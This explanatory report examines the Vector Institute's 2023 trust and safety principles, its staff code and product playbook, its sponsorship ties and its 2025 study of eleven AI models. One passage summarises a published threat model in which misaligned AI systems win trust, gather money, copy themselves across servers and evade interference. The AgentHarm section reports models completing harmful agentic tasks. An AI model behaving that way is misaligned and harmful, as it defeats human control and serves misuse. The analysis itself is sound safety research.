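# The Vector Institute's AI Trust and Safety Principles and its trustworthy AI research

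## The six principles and what they leave out

The Vector Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Vector) is a non-profit research institute in Toronto. It opened in March 2017 with $135 million in funding commitments for its first five years. According to Vector, the money comes from the federal government (through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research), the province of Ontario and nearly 40 companies. At the launch, more than 30 companies pledged over $80 million across ten years, according to the University of Toronto's *Toronto's Vector Institute officially launched*. These sponsors pay to take part in Vector's programs and get access to its research, training and graduates. Under the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Vector is one of three national AI institutes, with Amii in Edmonton and Mila in Montréal. All three are meant to turn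 research into commercial applications and help businesses adopt AI. A new federal strategy in June 2026 added commitments that include $130 million for commercializing AI research, according to BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*.

Vector's researchers and engineers also work on what they call trustworthy AI. Part of that work concerns large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that respond to prompts with text and often code. Vector compares these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Another part of the work is advising organizations. Vector's best-known advice is a list of six AI Trust and Safety Principles, which it published in June 2023.

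### A warning from Vector's own adviser

Vector had to respond when its chief scientific adviser, Geoffrey Hinton, left Google at the start of May 2023, six weeks before the principles appeared. Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI systems, left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) summarizes his interview with the New York Times. He warned that convincing fakes would leave people unable to know what was true, and that machines smarter than people, which he had once thought were at least 30 to 50 years away, no longer looked so distant. He also said scientists should not expand AI further until they understood whether they could control it. In March, several technology leaders had signed a letter calling on AI developers to pause their work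 for six months.

On 3 May the Vector Institute (2023) replied with a short public statement. Vector wrote that Hinton's cautions did not contradict its mission and if anything made it more legitimate. It said that ignoring the risks and pausing all AI research were both unhelpful, and that the best guard against misuse was to learn how to deploy AI responsibly. Vector also called on governments and institutions to enact "trust principles", and noted that Hinton would stay on as an unpaid adviser.

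In the remarks that DW reported, Hinton called for holding off on expanding these systems until someone knows whether people can control them. That request is narrower than a pause on all research, and harder to dismiss. Vector's statement does not address it. Agreeing would have been awkward for an institute that governments and sponsors pay to spread the use of AI, though nothing in the statement shows that this was the reason for the omission.

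### What each principle asks of an organization

The Vector Institute (2023) published the principles on 14 June. They run to about 300 words, with a sentence or two under each of six headings. Vector offered them to organizations in Canada and abroad that were writing their own AI policies, so it is fair to ask what a company commits to by adopting them, and whether a customer, journalist or regulator could tell if it met those commitments.

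**AI should benefit humans and the planet.** An organization commits itself to AI that drives inclusive growth, sustainable development and the well-being of society. It must "consider" equitable access to its systems and their effects on work, education, market competition and the environment. A company could meet that duty by discussing these issues in a meeting, and no outsider could show that it had failed to. The same paragraph has the two firmest commitments in the text, an explicit refusal to develop lethal autonomous weapons and a refusal to develop manipulative methods to drive engagement, including political coercion. Outsiders can sometimes find out whether a firm builds such weapons. The refusal to manipulate is much harder to apply because Vector gives no test for telling manipulation from ordinary persuasion. If a video service ranks clips by how long people will probably watch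 them, that could count as either.

**AI systems should be designed to reflect democratic values.** Vector commits to building "appropriate safeguards" so that systems uphold human rights, the rule of law, equity, diversity and inclusion. Systems should also comply with the law and meet the requirements of several jurisdictions at once. Courts and regulators can check legal compliance, but they could do that before anyone adopted the principles. To check the other commitments, an outsider would need to know which safeguards count as appropriate and how much unequal treatment is too much, and Vector gives no measure of either.

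**AI systems must reflect the privacy and security interests of individuals.** This is the only heading that uses "must" instead of "should", but the commitment under it is the thinnest. An organization promises that its systems will reflect privacy and security "appropriately for their intended uses". The commitment includes nothing about consent, limits on data collection or rules for deleting data. The organization decides which uses it intends and what is appropriate, so there is very little to check. The commitment also doesn't cover harm from unintended uses.

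**AI systems should remain robust, secure, and safe throughout their life cycles.** An organization that adopts this principle accepts that it must assess and manage risks continually, and that responsibility extends across the value chain, from suppliers to users. Continual assessment should produce records that an auditor with access could use to establish at least that someone did the work and when. But the organization need not show these records to anyone, and Vector sets no maximum acceptable level of risk.

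**AI system oversight should include responsible disclosure.** Citizens and consumers must be able to understand and challenge AI-based outcomes. This is the commitment ordinary people can best test. Someone refused a loan, for example, can ask the bank why and see whether they can dispute the answer. Vector also calls for disclosure of information about AI systems and support for AI literacy "for all stakeholders", but it doesn't specify what information should be disclosed or who should hear challenges.

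**Organizations should be accountable.** This principle covers the AI systems that an organization deploys or operates, so read literally, it excludes a company that only develops a model and licenses it to others. Vector does not specify to whom organizations are accountable. It does end the sentence by acknowledging that "government legislation and regulatory frameworks are necessary", which is unusual in a voluntary text. If a company endorsed the principles and then lobbied against any AI law, outsiders could point out that it was publicly contradicting the sixth one.

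### The debt to the OECD, and an older text from Montréal

Vector says it built on the approach of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries, including Canada. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Vector's six principles follow the OECD's five closely, in places phrase for phrase. For instance, Vector's phrases "inclusive growth", "sustainable development" and "well-being" make up the title of the first OECD principle.

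| Vector's principle | Nearest OECD principle | What Vector changed |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to humans and the planet | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Added the two refusals and effects on market competition |
| Democratic values | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Added fit across jurisdictions; dropped labour rights |
| Privacy and security | Part of the OECD's human rights principle | Gave privacy its own heading and merged it with security |
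| Robust, secure and safe systems | Robustness, security and safety | Added responsibility across the value chain |
| Responsible disclosure | Transparency and explainability | Added AI literacy; dropped the duty to make people aware that they are dealing with an AI system |
| Accountability | Accountability | Added the need for legislation; dropped traceability |

Traceability is probably the most serious omission. Under the OECD text, organizations should keep track of datasets, processes and decisions so that someone can later analyze what a system did and answer questions about it. Vector kept the right to challenge an outcome, but that right is hard to use without such records.

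The OECD revised its principles in May 2024, widening the gap between them and Vector's. Under the revision, organizations should have mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. They should address misuse, deliberate or not, and uses outside the intended purpose, which Vector's privacy principle does not cover. The revision also covers misinformation that AI amplifies. Vector's text included responsibility across the value chain and rules that work across borders a year before the OECD gave them more weight. Like Vector's principles, an OECD Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment, and an OECD committee must report on how they carry it out.

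Vector also borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system, "as of May 2023". It describes a machine-based system that influences its environment by producing "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for a given set of objectives. Very similar wording appears in the OECD (2022) framework for classifying AI systems, which took it from explanatory work on the 2019 principles, so Vector seems to have quoted the explanation rather than the legal text. A footnote shows that Vector knew the OECD was revising the definition, and the revision came less than five months later, on 8 November 2023. The OECD added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that generative AI is included, and allowed for implicit objectives and for systems that keep changing after deployment. Vector had presented its principles as a response to generative AI, but the definition it used does not list content as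 an output.

Vector says it "distilled" the shared values and best practices of the businesses, governments and researchers it works with into the principles. Discussions with companies and regulators in its earlier Managing AI Risk project shaped the language on risk. Vector names no participants and describes no public consultation. By contrast, over 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders took part in 15 workshops over three months for the Montréal Declaration on the responsible development of AI, according to its organizers. The Université de Montréal began work on that declaration in November 2017.

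The Montréal Declaration (2018) has ten principles and about sixty numbered clauses, many of them far more definite than anything in Vector's list. Public authorities must have access to the code of algorithms, both public and private. Developers must test systems before putting them on the market and open those tests to the authorities. Anyone who discovers errors, security breaches or data leaks must report them to the authorities and to the people affected. The Declaration also covers both of the things Vector refuses to do. The decision to kill must always rest with a human being, a clearer rule than Vector's phrase "lethal autonomous weapons", and developers must avoid creating dependency through techniques that capture attention. Vector's principles omit the rest. A heading on the Vector Institute's *AI Policy, regulation, and thought leadership* page claims that Vector "pioneered"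 AI trust and safety principles, which is hard to accept. Vector condensed existing principles into a shorter text, which is easier for a busy company to adopt.

### Existential risk in the introduction, and nowhere after it

Vector opens the document by saying that generative models have shown the public "the short-term and existential risks of AI". Existential risks threaten human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. None of the six principles mentions them, catastrophic harm of any kind, or the possibility that people lose control of an AI system, although newspapers had reported Hinton's warning about control six weeks earlier. A generous reading of "safe" in the fourth principle could cover all of these, but the list would not prompt a company drafting its policy from it to consider them.

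The other gaps are more practical. The two refusals rule out certain purposes but give an organization no guidance on when to halt a system that has a permitted purpose but does badly in tests. No principle provides for an outside audit. Organizations that embrace the principles "will signal their commitment", in Vector's words, but they sign nothing, are not listed in a register, and face no reporting requirement or penalty. A person may challenge an AI-based outcome, but the principles do not require anyone to correct it or compensate that person if the challenge succeeds. The principles also do not mention Indigenous peoples. Vector inherited this omission from the OECD's principles and the Montréal Declaration, but it is a strange one for a national institute in a country whose constitution recognizes Aboriginal and treaty rights.

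Four months later, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) set out the dangers of advanced AI and what companies and governments should do about them. Five of the paper's 24 authors had Vector affiliations: Hinton, Gillian Hadfield, Jeff Clune, Tegan Maharaj and Sheila McIlraith. (Vector's Managing AI Risk project was separate work with industry, from 2022.) The paper's central concern, which is missing from the principles, is that no one knows how to align AI behaviour reliably with complex values, so developers may build autonomous systems with goals that nobody intended. Such systems could win people's trust, acquire money, copy themselves across servers and exploit security flaws to avoid interference. Companies might also hand over control themselves, because checking the decisions of a fast, cheap machine costs money that competitors are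 not spending. The paper warns that this could lead to an irreversible loss of control and even human extinction.

Their demands are specific enough for an outsider to check. Large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Regulators should require developers to register models and report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and get access to advanced systems before release to test for dangerous abilities such as hacking or self-replication. Developers should be liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally capable systems, governments must be ready to license development and to pause it when worrying capabilities appear. Until such laws exist, companies should publish "if-then" commitments, which state what safety measures they will take if a model turns out to have a particular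 dangerous capability, and should let independent parties scrutinize those commitments.

The revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, *Science*, May 2024), goes further and puts the burden of proof on developers. Developers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. They would also have to give outside auditors deep access from the start of a model's development.

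The two documents have different readers, which partly explains what Vector left out. The paper is aimed at governments and the few companies training the most powerful models, and Bengio and colleagues themselves want to spare small and predictable systems from heavy rules. Licensing, model registration and the monitoring of supercomputers have little relevance to a Canadian insurer that buys a chatbot. But the same insurer could quickly adopt incident reporting, protection for employees who speak up, and a stopping point fixed in advance, and the principles omit these too. Vector also meant the principles to apply "from research through to implementation", which includes the people who build models as well as those who buy them.

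Vector has praised the paper but softened its recommendations. In *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024), the Vector Institute's chief executive, Tony Gaffney, spoke of "clear guidance", and the release explicitly mentioned loss of human control and extinction. But its summary of the recommendations changed the one-third share of research budgets to "a greater proportion" and omitted the calls to license development and to halt it.

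Vector already answered most of these objections in the 2023 document, where it calls the principles "a starting point" for organizations new to AI and invites more established ones to build on them. It adds that organizations should be prepared to revise their principles as the technology changes. This is a reasonable defence of a short first text, but it weakens with each year the text goes unrevised. In February 2026 Vector's website still carried the June 2023 wording, along with the OECD definition that lapsed in November 2023, and there is no public sign of a revised version. Vector does still use the principles. Its code of conduct, part of the terms for access to its premises, cites them as an example of best practice where no law applies, and they still guide *Principles in Action*, its playbook for teams that build products with AI.

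## From principles to company practice

Outsiders can check very little of what Vector's principles ask for, so the principles' value depends on whether engineers work differently after reading them. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute gave reasons to doubt that they would in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). At least 84 public and private initiatives had already published ethical principles for AI, and many of these resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt thought the resemblance was misleading because doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas a private AI developer's main duty is to shareholders. Medicine also has professional norms developed over centuries, and ethics committees that turn principles into rules for daily work. Doctors can lose their licence for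 negligence, a penalty that doesn't apply to software engineers in most countries because they don't need a licence to work.

Mittelstadt also warned that people can agree on a word such as "fairness" while disagreeing about what it requires, and may not notice until someone has to build something. He also cited a study in which the code of ethics of the ACM, a large professional association for computing, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of research on professional behaviour found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical conduct. Codes helped only when organizations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

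*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) offers one response to that last finding. It proposes that a company's internal auditors treat each declared principle as an objective, work out how a product could fail to meet it, and check for those failures before launch. Even vague principles would give the auditors a starting point. Vector's own response is its applied work, starting with the rules for its own staff.

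### Vector's own code of conduct

When it published the principles, the Vector Institute promised to update its code of conduct to match. The version of 13 November 2023 requires Vector's research, intellectual property and products, including joint projects, to comply with the law or, "in the absence of applicable legislation, industry best practices such as" the principles. The code binds employees, faculty members, research scientists, service providers and volunteers. They must report violations, and Vector can dismiss people who commit them. Vector also promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith, a protection the principles lack. On paper, this is the kind of enforcement that the meta-analysis found to matter.

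The wording has two loopholes. Where a law applies, a project only has to obey it, even if it requires less than the principles do. Canadian privacy law is an example. In the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), Vector's current chief executive, Glenda Crisp, told a committee that the Privacy Act dates from 1983, that the law covering companies dates from the early 2000s, and that both need refreshing because of AI. A Vector project could therefore satisfy the code by complying with laws she considers out of date. Where no law applies, the words "such as" let a project follow some other best practice. The code also doesn't cover sponsors' own products, so a bank that develops a model further after a joint project can do so under its own rules.

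### The playbook, from first idea to monitoring

The Vector Institute published its playbook, *Principles in Action*, on 27 March 2025, 21 months after the principles. In the PDF edition, it writes that the principles "guide every major decision we make" and presents the playbook as a bridge between them and its software tools. According to its *Resources* page, the tools include UnBIAS, which detects and corrects biased text, and CyclOps, which helps health organizations evaluate and monitor their models.

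In the first of the playbook's five stages, a team decides whether to use AI at all. The Vector Institute tells teams to start from a human need and then ask whether AI can meet it in a unique and helpful way. It advises against using AI if the system must always be predictable, if the harm from errors would outweigh a small gain in success rate, if the task involves ethical decisions, if simple rules would be enough, or if "Shipping fast is priority".

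The advice on building models is mostly about data. Teams should check that they have the right to use it, that it resembles their future users, and that the people who labelled it received fair pay. A team without representative data may limit the release to the groups it has data on, unless that would discriminate against a protected group. Models that affect someone's health, job, finances or treatment by the justice system should be explainable. Vector suggests adding input variables one at a time, where possible, to see how each one affects the model.

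Vector recommends a silent trial for testing in health care and other settings where errors could cause serious harm. The model makes predictions about new patients, but clinicians cannot see the predictions, so a bad one cannot affect anyone's care. Security staff should try to manipulate or confuse the system. People outside the development team should test it too, because developers tend to try only the uses they had in mind. Teams should also compare results across groups of users, since a good average can hide poor results for some groups.

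Vector advises companies to launch with a small, diverse group of users, preferably volunteers, and to add more in batches once the system meets its targets. Companies should tell users that the product uses AI, which restores a duty that Vector dropped when it adapted the OECD's text. Users should be able to reject or undo what the system suggests. Vector also wants companies to publish performance figures for different demographic groups, though it concedes that this "may put companies in an uncomfortable position".

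After launch, a named person should monitor the model. The team should compare incoming data with the training data, because a model can fail when its users change. It should also decide in advance what to do if a metric falls below a set level. This partly makes up for the principles' lack of a rule on when to halt a system. However, the company chooses the metric, the level and the response, which need not be a shutdown.

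An engineer would get far more from the playbook than from the principles, and it supplies some of the practical methods that Mittelstadt found missing. But Mittelstadt also observed that such methods mostly bring values and affected people into the discussion, and are poor at showing how far the finished product reflects those values. Much of the playbook has this weakness. Its fairness metrics are more promising because they produce numbers that someone can check.

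### A worked example: equalized odds

Vector recommends a metric called equalized odds without explaining it. In an invented example, a lender's model assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In each group, 500 would repay a loan and 500 would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, of the 500 who would repay | 450 (90%) | 350 (70%) |
| Approved, of the 500 who would not repay | 50 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
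| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 800 (80%) |

The model makes the right decision for 1,700 of the 2,000 applicants, so its pooled accuracy is 85%. That figure doesn't show that the model rejects 150 good applicants in group B and only 50 in group A.

Equalized odds requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and that people who would not repay do too. This model meets the second condition because it approves 10% of the people who would not repay in each group. It fails the first because it approves 90% of the people who would repay in one group and 70% in the other.

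Another metric on Vector's list, predictive parity, makes the same model look much better. It compares the share of approved applicants who repay, which is 450 of 500 in group A (90%) and 350 of 400 in group B (87.5%). A lender that reported only predictive parity could say it treats the groups almost equally. Vector doesn't say which metric suits which product, or how large a gap is acceptable. Two teams could therefore both promise fairness and build different systems, which is the problem Mittelstadt described.

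Equalized odds also doesn't specify how to fix the gap. The lender could meet both conditions by rejecting another 100 good applicants in group A, which would help nobody. A real lender also never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it would have to estimate the numbers that the test depends on.

### Time on site as a sign of happiness

The playbook is in tension with the principles on user engagement. In the first principle, Vector refuses to develop manipulative methods to drive engagement, yet in the playbook it encourages teams to measure engagement as a sign of satisfaction. The playbook says that happiness and well-being are very hard to measure, and recommends indirect signs instead: "if the user is happy, they will stay on the site longer", and a satisfied user will come back the next day. Someone who uses the site compulsively would also show both signs.

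Vector's playbook recommends A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product, and lists time spent and next-day visits among the things to compare. Measuring engagement isn't itself manipulation, and Vector doesn't tell teams to manipulate anyone, but a team that keeps picking the version with the higher figures may end up building a manipulative product without intending to. The playbook's reading list includes guides from Google, Meta, Apple and IBM, which may be one reason these standard industry metrics appear in the playbook.

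Vector tells teams to track several metrics, to include counter-metrics, and never to treat one number as proof that a product is good or responsible. A counter-metric, such as the number of people who delete the app, should get worse if the main metric improves in a way that harms users. Vector also suggests surveys, and calls A/B tests a means of improving parts of a product and "not the end goal". A careful team could use these safeguards to catch a manipulative design. But Vector doesn't say which counter-metric to pair with time on site, or what to do when the two conflict, which the first principle ought to settle.

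The playbook ends with a legal disclaimer. Vector does not guarantee that the contents are accurate or useful, and says nobody should act on them without a qualified adviser. This is odd in a guide meant to get people to act, but it is probably boilerplate, since Vector's annual report ends with the same text.

### The sponsors and what they pay for

Crisp told the senators that Vector has more than 300 partners, including start-ups, global companies and public bodies. Most of them are not paying sponsors. The Vector Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* lists 48 industry sponsors (nine platinum, 18 gold, two silver and 19 bronze) and more than 294 companies in FastLane, a free program for start-ups. At the 2017 launch, according to Canada NewsWire's *New artificial intelligence research institute launched in Toronto*, platinum sponsors committed $5 million each, gold sponsors $2.5 million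 and silver sponsors $500,000, while bronze sponsors paid $20,000 a year. Balakrishnan (2022), in *The Vector Institute at five*, an article for the Canadian news site The Logic, reported that bronze sponsors switched in 2018 from giving money to providing services, such as technical presentations.

Besides training and recruitment, sponsors get individual meetings with Vector's researchers and take part in joint projects. Vector counted 17 of these projects in 2025-26. In return, industry partners provided $9.1 million, about a quarter of Vector's $36.9 million revenue in 2024-25, according to its *2024-25 Financials*. Government grants made up about 60%.

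One joint project with published results was on detecting mule accounts, which are bank accounts criminals use to move illicit money, sometimes without the account holder's knowledge. Vector worked on it in early 2025 with RBC Borealis, the AI research arm of the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC). They used federated learning, in which each bank trains a model on its own customers' data and shares only the model's parameters, so no customer records leave the bank. A central system then combines the parameters into a joint model.

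RBC Borealis' *Detecting mule account fraud with federated learning* reports results from simulated data, with five datasets of a million records standing in for five banks. The team set each model to wrongly flag 5% of legitimate accounts and measured how much of the fraud it caught. Models trained separately caught 55% to 62%, and the joint model caught 59% to 66%, an improvement of two to seven percentage points for each simulated bank.

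This is a real but modest result for privacy, since the banks could learn from one another without pooling customer data. There is much less evidence that the system "ensures fairness". According to the case study, biased data could lead banks to flag innocent people from some social groups too often. The datasets were designed to test for bias, but RBC Borealis reports no error rates by group. If one account in 100 were fraudulent, a model with these settings would flag more than seven innocent customers for every fraud it caught. The result also does not show that banks are using the method. In a 2026 seminar notice, the Vector Institute wrote that industry adoption of privacy-enhancing technologies "remains slow".

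### Did any company change a product?

The annual report describes changes to a product from MedMe Health, a start-up that was building AI voice agents to handle patients' calls to pharmacies. MedMe needed to know whether the agents would give medical advice by accident, mishandle private information or struggle with different accents. With Vector's help, it built a set of stress tests, and it found and fixed safety and fairness problems before launch, which is the purpose of the principles. The account comes from Vector and its client, and Vector doesn't say what the problems were or how the agents performed afterwards.

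Vector's account credits the institute's support for this and does not mention the principles. The RBC case study refers to "Responsible AI principles" in general, not to Vector's. In the Vector Institute's *Responsible AI in Action* (2025), an executive at the retailer Canadian Tire praises Vector for training staff and helping to educate the board, but the article does not identify a product that changed as a result. To show that the principles themselves mattered, a company would need to name a design it had planned, the principle it conflicted with, and what the company built instead, and none of these accounts includes such an example.

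Crisp made the connection more directly in the Senate. She said Vector's engineers work with start-ups, and Vector sometimes lends them staff, to ensure they build products safely and ethically. She then cited the principles, wrongly calling them "among the first in the world". At least 84 sets existed by 2019. Her description of the engineers' work is more persuasive, because an engineer who spends months with a product team can make ethics part of its routine in a way that a published list cannot. However, the engineer has no power to punish a company that ignores the advice.

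### Sponsorship and independence

Jim Hinton, an intellectual property lawyer unrelated to Geoffrey Hinton, told Balakrishnan that Vector was "essentially a Canadian-funded skunkworks", or experimental lab, for Google, Nvidia, Uber and other large technology companies. Vector replied that sponsors get no rights to the intellectual property it creates, and that it had never had sponsorship agreements with many of the companies he named. The dispute was over who profits from Vector's research. Hinton did not accuse sponsors of influencing its findings, and the published projects contain no evidence that they have.

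The Vector Institute still has a reason not to publish a project that makes a sponsor look bad, because it depends on sponsors renewing their support. RBC renewed its platinum sponsorship in July 2026 for another five years, through 2032, according to PR Newswire's *Royal Bank of Canada extends Vector Institute sponsorship* (2026). The institute has a similar conflict when it tests AI models, since Cohere, one of the developers whose models it has tested, is a bronze sponsor.

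In Vector's favour, most of its money is public, and working with companies lets its engineers see systems that outsiders cannot. Mittelstadt wanted researchers to have more of this access so that they could write case studies of commercial AI and gather evidence of its harms. But Vector does not disclose all the details of its industry projects, as Balakrishnan reported, and it would not name a global consulting firm it had advised on chatbots. Other developers can learn from this work only if Vector publishes what its engineers find, including the failures.

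## Vector's tests of AI models

A company that follows the playbook still has to choose an AI model to build on, and most of what it knows about the candidates comes from their developers, who decide which scores to publish and how to run the tests. *This new test shows the pros and cons of major AI models* (Hemmadi, 2025) gives the example of Meta, which promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with scores from a different version than the one it released.

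Vector's engineers wanted to provide an outside check. A team of five began work in summer 2024, and the Vector Institute published the results in its *State of Evaluation Study* in April 2025.

### Eleven models and 16 benchmarks

Vector chose five open models, which anyone can download and run: Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral Large, Cohere's Command R+ and DeepSeek-R1. The six closed models, all from US companies, were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

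Eleven of the 16 benchmarks are single-turn, meaning the model gets one question and answers it once. They cover school and competition mathematics, science, common sense, short programming problems, following instructions, and questions about images. In one of Vector's examples, the model has to pick which of four terms, including parasitism and succession, is not a form of interaction between species.

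The other five are agentic benchmarks, in which the model takes a series of actions with tools. GAIA sets research questions that take several steps. Two "capture the flag" benchmarks test hacking, SWE-bench Verified tests the repair of real software, and AgentHarm tests how a model responds to harmful requests. Vector ran them with a ReAct agent (short for "reasoning and acting"), a simple program that works in a loop:

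1. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and asks for a tool, for example a command that lists the files in a folder.
3. The program runs the command and adds the output to the conversation.
4. The model reads the output and plans its next step. In a hacking test, it might notice a locked file and look for the password.
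5. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

Agentic tasks are harder partly because a mistake early in the loop can spoil everything after it.

All the tests ran on Inspect Evals, an open library of benchmarks. According to the Vector Institute's *Evaluation Leaderboard*, Vector developed the library with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the group Arcadia Impact. Each benchmark is code that supplies the tasks, runs the model and scores the result, so different laboratories can run the same test in the same way. They still have to choose the settings, which strongly affect the results. John Willes, who led the study, told Hemmadi that three evaluators given the same benchmarks will "come back with different results".

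### How close DeepSeek-R1 came

The scores below are percentages from a version of the leaderboard's data file in *Test*, a code change by jwilles on the site that hosts the leaderboard. This version has OpenAI's o3-mini in place of Qwen2.5.

| Model | Type | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | GPQA-Diamond (hard science) | MATH (competition problems) | HumanEval (short programs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Closed | 84.5 | 75.5 | 95.9 | 97.0 |
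| o3-mini | Closed | 79.2 | 73.7 | 96.9 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 83.8 | 70.5 | 92.7 | 95.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 77.6 | 61.0 | 79.4 | 94.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 75.6 | 57.8 | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 74.5 | 51.0 | 70.5 | 90.9 |
| Mistral Large | Open | 69.4 | 47.3 | 65.7 | 86.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open | 66.9 | 43.2 | 60.0 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 64.0 | 38.4 | 63.3 | 86.0 |
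| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Closed | 59.9 | 40.4 | 45.2 | 74.4 |
| Command R+ | Open | 44.1 | 31.9 | 26.3 | 62.2 |

A closed model came first on all four tests, but the open model DeepSeek-R1 was within a point of o1 on MMLU-Pro and five points behind on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek-R1 also beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o on every test in the table. Vector's summary that closed models "tended to outperform" open ones is fair for the best models but not for weaker ones, since Mistral Large, an open model, beat both of the small closed models on all four tests.

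Questions about images separated the models more. On MMMU, o1 scored 80.6% on multiple-choice questions and 69.8% on open-ended ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 64.8% to 41.5%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 57.0% to 17.0%. Every open-ended score is a multiple of 1/53, so that part probably had only 53 questions, each worth almost two percentage points.

### Weak results on software repair

Vector wrote that the agentic benchmarks "proved challenging for all 11 models", but the data file has agentic scores for only five, and DeepSeek-R1 is not among them. The claim that DeepSeek-R1 rivals the best closed models is therefore based only on single-turn tests.

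| Model | GAIA | InterCode-CTF (hacking) | In-House-CTF (hacking) | SWE-bench Verified | AgentHarm (lower is safer) | AgentHarm-Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 41.1 | 84.8 | 46.2 | 0.4 | 8.8 | 72.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.8 | 85.6 | 61.5 | 6.7 | 14.8 | 80.1 |
| o3-mini | 27.0 | 82.8 | 38.5 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 16.6 | 63.8 | 23.1 | 1.2 | 50.0 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.8 | 52.9 | 23.1 | 0.4 | 29.0 | 59.6 |

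o1 solved 97% of the short programming problems in the first table but only 0.4% of the repair tasks on SWE-bench Verified. Repairing software is harder because the model has to find the fault in a large body of someone else's code. Vector also attributed the low score to a lack of specialized scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it suitable tools and keeps it on track. A general ReAct agent has little of this. The scores therefore reflect both the model and the agent, and a company that judged o1's programming ability by the 0.4% alone could badly underestimate it.

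### What one AgentHarm score measures

AgentHarm tests whether a model with simulated tools will carry out harmful tasks that take several steps, such as arranging to buy a forged passport. A model scores higher the more of a task it completes, so lower scores are better. AgentHarm-Benign uses similar but harmless tasks to check whether a model with a low AgentHarm score is refusing to do harm or is just bad at using tools.

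Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.8% on the harmful tasks and 80.1% on the harmless ones. It could clearly do this kind of work, so its low harm score must come largely from refusals. The o3-mini model scored slightly lower on the harmful tasks, at 12.4%, but only 54.3% on the harmless ones, so its low harm score may come partly from a lack of ability rather than refusals.

The 14.8% is an average. A model could get it by doing a small part of every harmful task or by refusing most of them and completing the rest, and these are different problems for a company worried about misuse. A separate test at Princeton University suggests the second. Princeton HAL's *AgentHarm Benchmark* lists the same version of Claude with a harm score of 11.6% and a refusal rate of 88%. When the model did not refuse, it scored 92%, which means it carried out those harmful requests almost perfectly.

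Princeton's figures also support Willes's warning about evaluators. In Vector's test, o1 was safer than Claude, with 8.8% against 14.8%, but at Princeton Claude was safer, with 11.6% against 13.9%. These gaps are too small to justify choosing one model over the other. GPT-4o's score of about 50% is more reliable, because Princeton got 47% for a slightly later version.

Even an accurate score is weak evidence of how safe an agent is in use. The tools are simulated, and the requests are openly harmful, whereas a real criminal might split a job into parts that look innocent. The test also doesn't cover harm that nobody asked for, such as an agent deleting the wrong files during ordinary work. Companies that buy agents probably worry about this kind of harm more often.

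### How independent the study was

The Vector Institute (2025) called the evaluation independent and objective in its press release. Vector has a good claim to be independent of the largest developers, but it had ties to some of the organizations and tests involved.

Cohere's bronze sponsorship does not seem to have won Command R+ favourable scores. The model came last on 10 of the 12 single-turn tests it took. Vector treated it more gently in the write-up, promising to reveal "leaders and laggards" and naming GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the weaker agents, but the text never discusses how Command R+ did. Readers had to look at the charts or the leaderboard to find out. The write-up does include a feature on Cohere's research into multilingual AI.

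The role of Vector's own faculty is less worrying, because they gain if more people use their benchmarks but not if a particular model wins. Wenhu Chen developed MMMU and MMLU-Pro, and Victor Zhong developed OSWorld, a test of how well agents use a computer. Vector names OSWorld among the 16 benchmarks, but it is missing from both the leaderboard's list and the data file.

The choice of tests is a bigger weakness. Thirteen of the 16 benchmarks measure only ability. The two hacking tests measure an ability that could be dangerous, and AgentHarm is the only one that measures whether a model will do harm when asked. None measures bias, privacy or fairness, which are all in Vector's principles. The Vector Institute nevertheless says the study can help organizations assess models on "factors like bias".

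Vector's best answer to doubts about its independence is that it published the code, the questions and the models' responses. Outsiders can use these to find mistakes, and there are some. In the data file, the link for DeepSeek-R1's score on ARC-Easy, a science quiz, leads to a log dated October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released the model. The same log name appears under Command R+. The two models have different scores, so the error is probably in the link rather than the score. Most developers publish too little detail about their own test results for anyone to notice such an error.

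### A record of early 2025

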